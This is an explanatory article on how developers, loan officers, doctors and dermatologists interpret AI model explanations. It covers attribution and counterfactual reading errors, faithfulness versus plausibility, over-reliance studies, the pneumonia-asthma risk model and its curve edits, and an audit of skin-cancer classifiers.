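# Human interpretation of AI model explanations by developers and domain experts

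## What people add to a model's explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research tries to make the behaviour of AI models understandable to people. Most of its methods produce a number, a chart, a coloured picture or a short phrase rather than an explanation in the ordinary sense. Someone, such as the developer who built the model or a doctor, lender or social worker who uses it, then has to work out what the output means and whether to believe the model.

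People can add a wrong explanation to an accurate statement about their credit score. Americans who check their FICO score, a rating that many lenders use, usually receive a few "reason codes" with it. According to myFICO's *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?*, the most influential factor comes first. One code that sometimes appears as a risk factor is "No recent revolving balances", which means that the person has paid off every credit card, according to *Understanding Credit Score Risk Factors* by the credit bureau Experian. This looks like a mistake to someone who has just done so, unless they know that an account has to show activity over time before it enters the calculation. Without that fact, they could easily conclude that debt is good for the score and start carrying a balance, when a small purchase each month, paid in full, would be enough.

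### Three kinds of system

In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) called the reasoning that people add to a model's explanation "human post processing". They searched ten years of conference papers in machine learning, language processing, computer vision and cognitive science for words such as "explain" and "interpret", and found that the fields used them differently. Some researchers meant how a whole model works, while others meant how it gets from one particular input to an output. The paper sorts AI systems into three kinds.

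A system is opaque when the user cannot see or cannot follow the path from input to output. The paper's example is a closed-source product that an organisation licenses from a maker who does not want to reveal how it works. A system whose code anyone may inspect is also opaque if the code gives no insight into how the system gets from inputs to outputs.

An interpretable system is one whose mathematics the user can study and understand. The standard example is a regression model, which multiplies each input factor, such as age or income, by a fixed weight and adds up the results. An analyst can compare the weights to see how much each factor matters. This takes some training, and according to the paper, most users are unlikely ever to be able to do the same with a deep neural network, which transforms its inputs many times in ways learned from data.

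*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) describes a comprehensible system as a "communicating black box". Such a system produces words, pictures or other symbols along with its output, and the user can reason about them. Its inner workings may stay entirely hidden. In the paper's example, an image-recognition system names the objects in a photograph, and a viewer infers from the names that the objects are the sort found in a factory.

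Which kind a system belongs to depends partly on who is looking at it. Doran and his co-authors compare this to how a doctor gives a patient the main indications from the tests but can take a colleague through the technical reasoning from symptoms to diagnosis. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, treat opacity as a matter of degree. Their example is the decision tree, a flowchart of questions that ends in a prediction. Most people with a little training can follow a small tree, but hardly anyone can take in a very large one, even though it is made of the same simple steps. A widely cited survey, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues' *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), includes the audience in its definition of explainability. The three kinds are therefore best read as rough descriptions of what a particular user has to work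 with.

The symbols themselves come in a handful of common forms:

- A curve shows how the model's output moves as one input factor changes.
- An attribution is a number or colour for how much one input factor, or one region of an image, contributed to a particular output.
- A heat map lays attributions over a picture or a text, so that the parts with the most influence stand out.
- A counterfactual is an altered version of the input that changes the output, for instance the same loan application with a higher income and a different result.
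- An internal feature is a recurring pattern of activity inside a neural network that researchers try to name, say one that appears whenever a text mentions medicines.

### Enabling an explanation without giving one

The central claim of Doran and colleagues' 2017 paper is that interpretable and comprehensible systems "enable explanations of decisions, but do not yield explanations themselves". In their view, an explanation needs a line of reasoning that leads from features of the input to the decision, in terms a person understands. The rules in a decision tree show how the model reached its output, but not why that route was sensible. A list of objects in a photograph provides premises but no inference. In both cases, users complete the argument with what they already know.

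The 2017 claim seems right in general, but how much the reader has to add varies from very little to nearly everything. The claim can look too strict when a decision tree refuses a loan because the applicant's income is under a certain figure and two payments are overdue, since most people would call that an explanation. Besold and Uckelman hold that a reason is an explanation only if it bears on what the asker wants to know, lets the asker act in a more informed way, and is at least roughly true. Telling a refused applicant that the algorithm's answer was "no" gives a reason for the refusal but doesn't explain it. By the same test, the rule about income and overdue payments may well satisfy an applicant who wants to know what to put right, but it will not satisfy an auditor who wants to know why the bank's model draws the line at that income.

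Sokol and Flach put the same idea into a formula:

Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Background Knowledge)

People understand a model by reasoning about what it discloses in light of what they already know, though a program may also do the reasoning. Disclosure alone may therefore not be enough for understanding. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (Sokol and Vogt, 2023) cites an experiment by Bell and colleagues in which people saw a drawing of a complete decision tree and had to name its most important factor. They tended to pick the factor in the first question, at the top of the tree, which is not necessarily the most important one.

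### Five qualities that people judge

People rarely want an explanation for its own sake. They want to settle something about the model, and Doran and colleagues list five "traits" that come up in this connection. The paper names them without defining them and hardly separates the first two. Put as questions, they come to roughly this:

- Confidence: how likely is it that this output is correct?
- Trust: should I let my own decision depend on the model?
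- Safety: could somebody come to harm if people act on the output?
- Ethicality: does the model reach its output on grounds that a decent person could defend?
- Fairness: does the model treat people alike where they have a claim to like treatment?

All five depend on more than the model. A user's trust depends on their past experience with AI systems and any bias for or against them, and their confidence in an interpretable system depends on whether they can follow the mathematics. Besold and Uckelman therefore consider it problematic to require a system to inspire confidence and trust.

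The 2017 paper holds that a user can evaluate a model's safety, ethicality and fairness only by understanding societal standards as well as being able to reason about the symbols or the mathematics. It gives little argument for this, but an example supports the claim. Suppose a regression model takes twelve points off a loan applicant's score because of the applicant's postcode. The weights show the deduction, but not whether it is acceptable for a lender to count a postcode against someone. Two analysts who agree on every fact about the model may still disagree about that. Judging safety also requires standards, because counting accidents and misdiagnoses does not settle how much harm is tolerable, or in exchange for what benefit.

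The paper treats human reasoning about a model's decisions as both a danger and a safeguard. It says that leaving explanations to human analysts "can be dangerous", since analysts with different background knowledge may explain the same decision differently. But it also calls it fortunate that present systems leave reasoning about safety, ethics and fairness to the user, who can act as a "stopgap" and prevent others from acting on an unethical or unfair recommendation. These positions are in tension because a stopgap is only as good as the person's understanding of why the model made the recommendation, which the paper elsewhere treats as unreliable. The paper proposes a reasoning engine that would write the explanation, which addresses the first concern but leaves open what would happen to the stopgap.

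### Four steps, and a loan application

Doran and colleagues treat post-processing as a single act, but dividing it into four steps makes it easier to see where it goes wrong. The person first works out what the number, word or picture represents, then forms a hypothesis about why the model behaves this way, compares the hypothesis with domain knowledge or a norm, and finally reaches a verdict.

In a hypothetical example, a bank's model gives a loan applicant 42 points out of 100, and the bank normally lends at 50 or above. The loan officer's screen shows the average applicant's score, 48, and four attributions: −14 for time at current address (eight months), −6 for share of card limit in use, +9 for income, and +5 for payment record. Added to 48, these give the applicant's score of 42.

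The first number means that eight months at the present address lowered this score by 14 points relative to the average, more than any other factor did. It describes only the current value's contribution, and a curve or a counterfactual would be needed to show how the score changes with that value. If the officer tells the applicant that another few years at the same address will win back the 14 points, the officer is adding a claim that the attribution doesn't support.

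Lay readers often draw conclusions that a model's explanation does not support, without noticing. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored requests for a higher credit-card limit. Four took the sign and size of an attribution as a guide to what would happen if the applicant's figure changed. Seven thought the factors in a counterfactual were the most important ones for the original score, and all nine tried to judge importance from the shape of a curve, which does not show it. The team then tested 316 people online, with "cannot tell from this explanation" among the possible answers. People who saw attributions with only a brief note answered 67.6% of the answerable questions correctly but recognised just 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. For curves, the share of unanswerable questions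 recognised was 16.4%. Loan officers may do better, but the study did not test professionals.

At the second step, the officer has to explain the −14. The officer might naturally think that people who have just moved lead less settled lives and miss more payments, and that the model learned this from past loans. Or perhaps the bank's older records show a missing address history as zero months, and the branches that kept careless records also made careless loans. The model would then have learned to penalise bad paperwork. Both explanations fit the number equally well, and nothing on the screen shows which is right. An officer who thinks only of the first probably won't realise there could be another.

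The third step brings in what the officer knows. The officer remembers several customers who had recently moved and then defaulted, but has forgotten the many movers who paid on time, because defaults are memorable. The story therefore seems to check out. A second possible error is to check only whether the factor predicts default, and not whether using it complies with the bank's policy. If the policy forbids marking people down for having recently immigrated, the factor may do so indirectly, because new arrivals nearly always have short address histories.

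Finally the officer judges the application, and perhaps the model too. The typical error here is to conclude too much. The officer sees that the top factor looks sensible, which is only weak evidence about the model, but decides that the model is sound and stops looking at the attributions on the next fifty applications.

Errors at different steps can also cancel out. The officer may rely on a false story to refuse a loan that would have gone bad, so a correct verdict does not show that the reasoning was correct. Separating the steps also helps explain the two attitudes in the 2017 paper. The danger it describes lies mainly in the second step, where readers form different hypotheses about a matter of fact, while the stopgap applies to the third and fourth. A machine could in principle do the second step and leave the rest to people, but they would then be applying their standards to a story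 they had not worked out themselves.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The numbers on the officer's screen, assumed to be correct so far, may be wrong, because many explanation methods only approximate what the model computed. When the approximation is bad, even someone who reads the explanation perfectly ends up with a wrong account of the model. Researchers use "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, and "plausibility" for how convincing people find it.

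In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that the field was confusing plausibility, or how convincing people find an explanation, with faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's computation. An explanation can easily have one quality without the other. For example, a program trained on justifications written by people can attach similar ones to a model's outputs. It will learn to write what people find convincing, but nothing guarantees that the text matches the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the attached explanation reflects how the model reached it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst possible case. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats the warning for language models,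 whose fluent and persuasive explanations can fail to capture the computations that led to the answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that even careful readers cannot spot an unfaithful explanation, because anyone who knew the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. Tests of faithfulness therefore have to use the model itself. For example, researchers can delete the words that a heat map marks as important and check whether the model's output changes. If it does not, the heat map was probably wrong.

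An explanation can improve people's performance without being faithful to how the model reached its answer, which matters for any study that judges explanations by how well people do with them. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject the answers with highlighted punctuation, and their results would improve, although none of the highlights would show how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They would prefer that researchers measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

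Even a faithful explanation can fail. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) traces a further group of failures to how well the user understands the model's reasoning process, however convincing the explanation is. The loan officer had this problem with the −14, even though it was accurate.

### Over-reliance and calibration

Suppose the officer's applicant has lived at the same address for eight years, but a clerk typed "months". The officer notices the error but still refuses the loan, because 42 is below 50. This is over-reliance, which means following a model's output when it is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting an output that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reserves the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. High agreement with a model is not evidence of appropriate reliance,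 since a person who accepts everything will also agree with it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that over-reliance is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude. An officer with a queue of applicants, for example, may follow a score that he or she does not much trust.

Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. A well-calibrated person who is 80% sure of each of a hundred judgements gets about eighty right. Explanations can make people less well calibrated. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people read a language model's explanation and estimated the chance that its answer was correct. Their estimates were generally too high, and longer explanations raised them further even when the extra length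 did not improve accuracy. These overestimates shrank when the researchers had the models word their explanations to match their internal confidence, the probability the model assigned to its answer. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old, but the finding concerns readers at least as much as models.

One reason may be that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and do not weigh its content, a suggestion that *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) takes from earlier experiments. The evidence for this is mixed. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially affected calibration, although calibration differed between the two datasets its participants worked on.

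The task seems to matter a good deal. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles and revealed the AI's help in stages. Seeing the AI's explanation made participants more confident but no more accurate. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66 alone, 3.61 after the answer, and 3.81 after the explanation.

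The same team found nearly the opposite with verbal logic questions from the American law-school admission test. The AI answered 60% of the questions correctly. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while people who also read the language model's explanations scored 72.5%, better than the AI. This is perhaps because readers can check a written argument line by line against the question, which is much harder with a verbal account of a visual pattern. The experiment did not test that directly, and each group had only 20 people. When the AI was wrong, people who read the explanations still found the right answer only 47.5% of the time.

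## Doctors reading a pneumonia risk model

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, where care is cheaper and, for them, safer. One method produced readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Doctors would expect the opposite, since asthma is a lung disease.

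*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains the rule. Asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule described the records correctly, but a hospital that relied on it might send asthmatic patients home without the care that had kept them alive.

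The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, and the team assumed that these had learned the same pattern. There were several ways to correct a network for asthma. The worry was that nobody could see what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home. The team went ahead with logistic regression, which gives each factor a single weight. It had picked up the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see that weight and change it. This choice cost some accuracy. On one dataset logistic regression had an AUC of 0.77, against 0.86 for the neural network. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.)

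### How the model adds up a risk

For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues went back to another of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% died. They fitted a generalized additive model, which gives every input factor its own curve and can include extra terms for selected pairs of factors:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

Here p is the predicted probability of death, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. The constant β₀ sets the starting level, each f is the curve for one factor, and each fᵢⱼ is the joint effect of two factors. For example, cancer raised the predicted risk most in the youngest patients. The pneumonia model had 46 curves and ten pairs. Adding up a patient's values on every term gives exactly the model's output, so the curves represent the model faithfully, unlike an after-the-fact approximation.

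The sum is on a logarithmic scale, which makes the contributions hard to read as changes in risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that asthma contributes −0.3 for a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10%. The odds are 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.111. Adding −0.3 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^(−0.3), or about 0.74, which gives 0.082. The risk is then 0.082 / 1.082, or about 7.6%. The same −0.3 lowers a 50% risk to about 43%, a drop of seven points instead of two and a half. Caruana and colleagues also shift each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero, which makes −0.3 a comparison with the average pneumonia patient, not a healthy person.

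### From a lower score to a cause

The asthma term in the 2015 model also lowered the predicted risk. The term reflects the difference in risk between patients with and without asthma whose other recorded values are alike, given the care each received. It would therefore be a causal error to conclude that the same patient would be in more danger without asthma. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen to that patient at home, which the term doesn't show.

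Few doctors would make this mistake about asthma, because the curve slopes the opposite way from what they expect, so they look for a hidden cause. The mistake is easier to make when a curve slopes as expected, because doctors have no obvious reason to question it, even though differences in treatment may have distorted it just as much.

The intensive care explanation came from people, since the model showed only the direction and size of the asthma term. The 2015 paper states this well-known explanation as fact but gives no figures on how many asthmatic patients went to intensive care or how they fared there, and none of the 46 input factors records treatment. Later accounts are more careful. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, write that the pattern was "presumably" due to timely and aggressive therapy.

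"Timely" and "aggressive" are different explanations for asthmatic patients' lower risk. If these patients seek help sooner, their pneumonia may be milder when they arrive, and part of their lower risk might remain if they were treated at home. If their risk was lower because of intensive care, treating them at home would remove that protection. A third possibility, which neither paper raises, is that some asthma attacks were recorded as pneumonia. The curve is consistent with all three explanations.

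The intensive-care explanation is still credible. It fits what doctors would expect hospitals to do with a breathless asthmatic, and the pattern appeared in the rules, the logistic regression and the additive model, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one algorithm. The doctors had stronger grounds for rejecting the asthma term than for their explanation of it, because a reasonable suspicion was enough to justify removing the deduction. Sending home a patient who needs intensive care is far worse than admitting one who does not.

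Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which the 1990s team had not noticed. In their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, but they would edit these two terms only if further investigation confirmed it.

People can easily come up with explanations for the model's age curve. Predicted risk jumps at about 67 and again at about 86, then falls after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may change people's insurance and activity, that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, and that the fall after 100 is probably due to chance because so few patients are that old. Weld and Bansal wonder whether centenarians get more aggressive care. Both groups present these explanations as guesses, and the model provides no way to choose between them.

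The heart-rate curve led to a firmer result because the team could check their explanation for its shape against the data. The curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the team found no patients with a recorded rate in that range. Apparently hospital staff had treated those rates as normal and entered zero.

The asthma account could be tested too. Weld and Bansal suggest retraining the model with an added factor for whether the patient had recently seen a lung specialist. If asthma then raised the predicted risk, that would support the account. Intensive care could also be used as a factor in this test, but not in the finished model, which has to make its prediction before the patient is admitted.

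### Editing the curves

Caruana later helped build GAM Changer, a browser-based tool for making such corrections (Wang, Kale and colleagues, *Interpretability, Then What?*, 2022). It shows one curve at a time. The user can select part of the curve and flatten it, move it, draw a straight line across it, make it rise or fall steadily, or delete its effect. The program recalculates the model's accuracy after each edit, shows which kinds of patients the edit affects, and keeps a history where users can record their reasons and undo changes.

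A researcher used it on the pneumonia model during a video call with a physician and two colleagues. They set the effect of asthma on the prediction to zero. Wang and colleagues call this conservative, because one could argue that asthma should raise the risk, and say that further experiments are needed. The group also raised the curve for people over 100 to the level of slightly younger patients. This edit affected 28 patients in the sample, turned two correct predictions into false alarms and lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004.

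A physician on the team edited a second model, trained on 26,564 child patients to predict who should be treated for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predicted risk dipped slightly at temperatures of 103–104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip so that these children would not look healthier than they were. The physician kept a plateau in the breathing-rate curve at moderately fast rates, because bronchiolitis and asthma often cause these without sepsis. Purely mechanical smoothing would have removed the plateau. Wang and colleagues report that a large hospital was going to use an adapted version of the model.

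None of this shows that the edits were right. In the formal evaluation, seven data scientists each spent about an hour using the tool on a loan model. They rated it 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use and 7 for enjoyment, but nobody measured whether edited models lead to better decisions about patients. Accuracy on past records can't show whether an edit is right either. If intensive care did save the asthmatic patients, correct and mistaken edits would both make the model fit those records worse.

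A mistaken belief can therefore enter the model unnoticed. Many of the physicians' edits raised the predicted risk, so an error in them would probably lead to unnecessary treatment. But the sepsis team also removed a peak in predicted risk at about 96°F because they knew of no physiological reason for it. If the peak was real, the edited model underestimates the danger to some children.

Experts may also disagree about what to change. The loan model rated applicants with very little debt as less likely to repay than those with slightly more. Five of the seven data scientists thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one to keep the curve moving in one direction and the other because they thought a model should not penalize people for having no debt. One of them worried that "anyone behind the model can just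 add whatever relationship they want". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards cannot guarantee protection against harmful bias or deliberate manipulation.

Another approach is to allow an expert's change only if the model still fits the data well. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) describes searching among well-fitting models for one with the requested shape, such as a blood-pressure curve that only falls. This helps guard against mistaken beliefs, but it could also block a justified correction where the records are misleading, as they probably are for asthma.

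### Rudin's argument

The asthma case is good evidence for the argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of opaque ones with explanations attached. Such explanations cannot be perfectly faithful, because a perfectly faithful explanation could replace the model. A judge or doctor who knows something that is not in the database also cannot tell whether an opaque score already takes it into account.

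Rudin rejects the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for data made up of meaningful factors. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from understanding the results and correcting the data. The pneumonia results also fit this view, with an AUC of 0.857 for the additive model with pairs, 0.846 for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid an opaque model wherever an interpretable one performs equally well.

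Rudin also gives a reason to expect that accurate interpretable models exist. Limited data usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, known as the Rashomon set, and a large and varied set probably includes a model that people can understand. Rudin concedes that a small change to the data or the algorithm may then produce a completely different model, but sees an advantage in having many accurate models, because experts can choose the one they find easiest to interpret.

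That seems right if the aim is a model that people can inspect and correct, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to learn about patients from the curves. If many models fit the data equally well, a doctor who studies one of them sees only one of the possible explanations.

### Different curves from the same data

In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), Chang, Tan and colleagues compared several algorithms for fitting additive models on ten datasets. Four of the best differed by less than 0.2 percentage points in average AUC. On the pneumonia data, all four scored between 85.0% and 85.3%, so there was almost no reason to prefer one for its accuracy.

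Models that predicted about equally well could still have very different curves. On records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, one algorithm produced a model in which race had no effect on the predicted chance of reoffending, while another produced one in which race had a strong effect. Their AUCs were 74.5% and 74.3%. The first algorithm relies mostly on a few strong factors, so any effect of race can show up in correlated factors instead. An auditor who saw only the first model might well conclude that there was no racial bias to investigate.

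Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, explain the mathematics. Suppose that two factors always have the same value, x. For any function h,

f₁(x) + f₂(x) = [f₁(x) + h(x)] + [f₂(x) − h(x)]

Both sides give identical predictions, but the curves on the right can have almost any shape. Real factors are rarely identical, but when they are strongly related, very different curves can give nearly identical predictions. *InstaSHAP* (2025) reports accuracies between 90.6% and 91.5% for five additive models trained in the usual way on the same hospital data, and attributes much of the variation between their curves to related factors. Zhang and colleagues urge caution about calling such models suitable for safety-critical use, and recommend showing experts several good models instead of one.

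This affects the asthma edit, because wheezing and chronic lung disease are also among the 46 factors and probably often occur together with asthma. The model may have spread the benefit of intensive care over all three terms. If so, setting the asthma term to zero removes only part of that benefit. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining could be worse, because the other two terms might then pick up the asthma term's share.

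The choice of algorithm also affects which oddities a doctor sees. In one set of intensive-care records, someone had filled in missing values of an oxygen measurement with the average, 332. Doctors seldom take this measurement in healthier patients, so the predicted risk dropped sharply at exactly 332. Algorithms that allow sudden jumps showed the drop, but one that draws smooth curves blurred it, so a doctor reading the smooth version would have had no reason to ask about it.

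Jumps in a risk curve can also mislead. In the same records, Chang and colleagues found dips in risk near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. They attribute these to treatment, since doctors use the three values as thresholds for more aggressive care. This explanation is persuasive and resembles the one about asthma, but at least some of the pattern may come from the algorithm rather than from treatment. When the team generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, the algorithms that allow jumps still produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225.

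### How well doctors read the curves

*An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct evidence. Twelve doctors at a German university hospital watched a ten-minute introduction, then studied eight graphs from a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Four graphs agreed with medical knowledge and four contradicted it. The doctors read off values correctly 91% of the time and correctly judged 83% of yes-or-no statements about the graphs, where guessing would give about 50%. They typically rated their confidence as "certain". Hegselmann and colleagues see a risk that doctors will overestimate how well they understand such graphs. Data scientists also make mistakes with these graphs.

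The doctors also had to say whether they would keep each graph in the model. They mostly agreed on what the graphs showed, but their agreement on whether to keep them was 0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors applied different standards. Some kept most of the graphs and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others kept only what matched their medical knowledge. Twelve doctors is a small sample, and the researchers wrote the questionnaire themselves, but the gap between the two levels of agreement is large.

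Recent studies with clinicians have mostly looked at other kinds of explanation. In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), clinicians said that charts of each factor's contribution would take significant time to interpret in practice, especially when they had to work out how several factors combine. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) write in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* that it remains unclear which types of explanation clinicians value most. Hegselmann and colleagues point out that doctors can check an additive model's curves once, before the model goes into use, instead of checking an explanation for every patient. But if doctors agree as little as those twelve did, the final model will depend heavily on who checks it.

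## Dermatologists auditing skin-cancer classifiers

The doctors who edited the pneumonia and sepsis models worked with named factors, such as asthma or temperature. A model that classifies photographs receives only pixels, so people have to find out what it responds to before they can judge whether it should. For example, *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a certified skin-cancer classifier that wrongly gave higher melanoma scores when the skin had surgical markings. Its specificity, the share of harmless cases it correctly clears, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%.

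Heat maps are the usual way to explain image models, but they show only where the influential pixels are. If a heat map highlights a mole, the reader still doesn't know whether its colour, pattern or border influenced the model. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues instead used counterfactual images and made expert interpretation a formal stage of their method, with dermatologists describing the differences in words. The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

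The team audited five classifiers. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic classifier, and ModelDerm is an earlier version of a classifier that later received European approval. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are smartphone apps, and SIIM-ISIC is a smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition. The developers of some other prominent systems declined to share them. None of the five satisfactorily distinguished melanomas from harmless look-alikes on the only photographs certain to be new to all of them.

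### Two altered versions of each image

A separate AI model, the generator, alters the photographs. The team trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. One collection held ordinary clinical photographs, and the other held dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. Training a generator means making the following sum as small as possible:

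loss = L(realism) + L(target output) + λ · L(similarity)

The terms grow when the altered image looks artificial, when the classifier's output misses the target, and when the generator can't turn the altered image back into the original. The weight λ sets how much similarity counts. The original method set λ to 100, but the team lowered it to 3 after inspecting the images, so that people could see the differences. The visibility of the changes therefore depends on the researchers' choice of λ as well as on the classifier's behaviour.

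The generator makes a "benign" version of each photograph, with a target melanoma score of 0.05, and a "malignant" version, with a target of 0.95. The dermatologists compare these two versions with each other, not with the original. Suppose a generator slightly smooths every image it produces. Someone who compared the original with the malignant version might conclude that smooth skin raises the melanoma score. Both generated versions would be equally smooth, so comparing them avoids this mistake. The comparison doesn't help with artifacts that the generator adds to only one of the two versions.

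DeGrave and colleagues also corrected a flaw in the original method, which could alter image features that the classifier ignored. Suppose the images a classifier calls malignant happen to show more hair. The original realism check compared each malignant version with real images that the classifier called malignant, so it would have favoured extra hair even if hair had no effect on the score. The new check compares generated images with real images in general.

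The team then screened the pairs, keeping one only if its two versions fell on opposite sides of the classifier's decision threshold, because otherwise the visible differences might not matter to the decision. Two dermatologists rejected images with obvious flaws, such as droplet-shaped blobs, which could hide or imitate a meaningful change. An original image stayed in the study only if its pairs passed for all five classifiers, so that the classifiers could be compared on the same cases. The final set had 92 of the 889 clinical photographs and 100 of the 20,260 dermoscopic images, which makes 960 pairs across the five classifiers. The findings may not hold for images that the generators handle badly.

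### Naming the differences

Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, read the pairs independently. They did not know which version was which, or which classifier a pair came from. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and then listed what differed and in which direction. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The team merged similar descriptions into a list, with "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent" as one entry. The dermatologists used this list for the remaining pairs but could add to it. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would have taken each dermatologist roughly 24 hours.

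DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), includes a revised text of the audit and credits two co-authors with analysing the images. They presumably had their own expectations about the classifiers, which makes the blinding more important. However, the blinding applied only to the naming of differences. The team decided afterwards which differences a classifier ought to use, based on the medical literature and the opinions of two dermatologists.

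An attribute's score for a given direction is the share of readings that mention it in that direction. Suppose that, of 200 readings of one classifier's pairs, 60 note more hair in the benign version and 20 note more hair in the malignant version, giving scores of 0.30 and 0.10. The team assigned a direction only if it was at least twice as common as the opposite one, so hair would count towards benign.

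### What the classifiers responded to

The dermatologists noted darker pigment in the lesion in most pairs, and it was the most common difference for every classifier and both kinds of image. It usually went with the malignant version, as a dermatologist would expect. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which it had not been trained on. More colours also tended to go with malignancy, and three classifiers responded to atypical pigment networks, irregular meshes of pigment that dermatologists also look for.

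Many differences were outside the lesion. Scanoma and ModelDerm tended towards benign predictions when the surrounding skin had a more pronounced texture. Hair was usually associated with benign predictions in dermoscopic images, but sometimes with malignant ones in clinical photographs. Pinker skin was a difference in up to 42% of dermoscopic pairs, depending on the classifier. The pink tint often covered the whole image, which suggests that it came from the lighting or the camera's colour balance, not the patient.

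The team tested the effect of colour directly by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and recording how the outputs changed. Pinker images lowered DeepDerm's melanoma scores and raised Scanoma's, as the dermatologists' notes had implied. This is good evidence that the notes were right about colour. Most of the other attributes haven't been tested this way, because existing tools can't reliably add or remove a feature such as a pigment network without changing anything else.

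The dermatologists and the classifiers generally agreed on which version of an image looked more like melanoma. For ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, however, agreement was worse than chance (a negative Cohen's kappa), meaning that the dermatologists tended to choose the opposite image. Scanoma had the highest agreement on both kinds of image, although other classifiers were more accurate. Agreement with specialists is therefore a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. A classifier may respond to the signs dermatologists expect but weight them wrongly.

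The most worrying difference was darker background skin, which was the second most common in the clinical photographs and consistently appeared in the malignant version. Sometimes only the edge of the lesion or a shadow was darker, but in other pairs the darkening covered the skin more evenly. The classifiers may respond to skin tone, to lighting or to both. DeGrave later tried to separate the two effects by changing the brightness of the images, but the results depended on the method used. Relying on either would be a fairness problem, because cameras often reproduce dark skin less well than light skin.

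It is also hard to say which background signs are illegitimate. Skin texture and colour balance are both "undesirable" in the 2023 journal abstract, but "potentially undesirable" in the earlier text. The cautious wording seems better for texture, since grooves in the skin may indicate the patient's age, sun exposure or the lesion's location on the body. Colour balance almost certainly reflects only how someone took or processed the picture.

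Brown spots on the surrounding skin are also difficult to judge. No established guideline for diagnosing melanoma includes them, but the thesis cites a later study in which melanomas had sun damage around them more often than harmless moles did. An auditor who dismissed brown spots as irrelevant might have removed a useful signal.

### What the counts leave out

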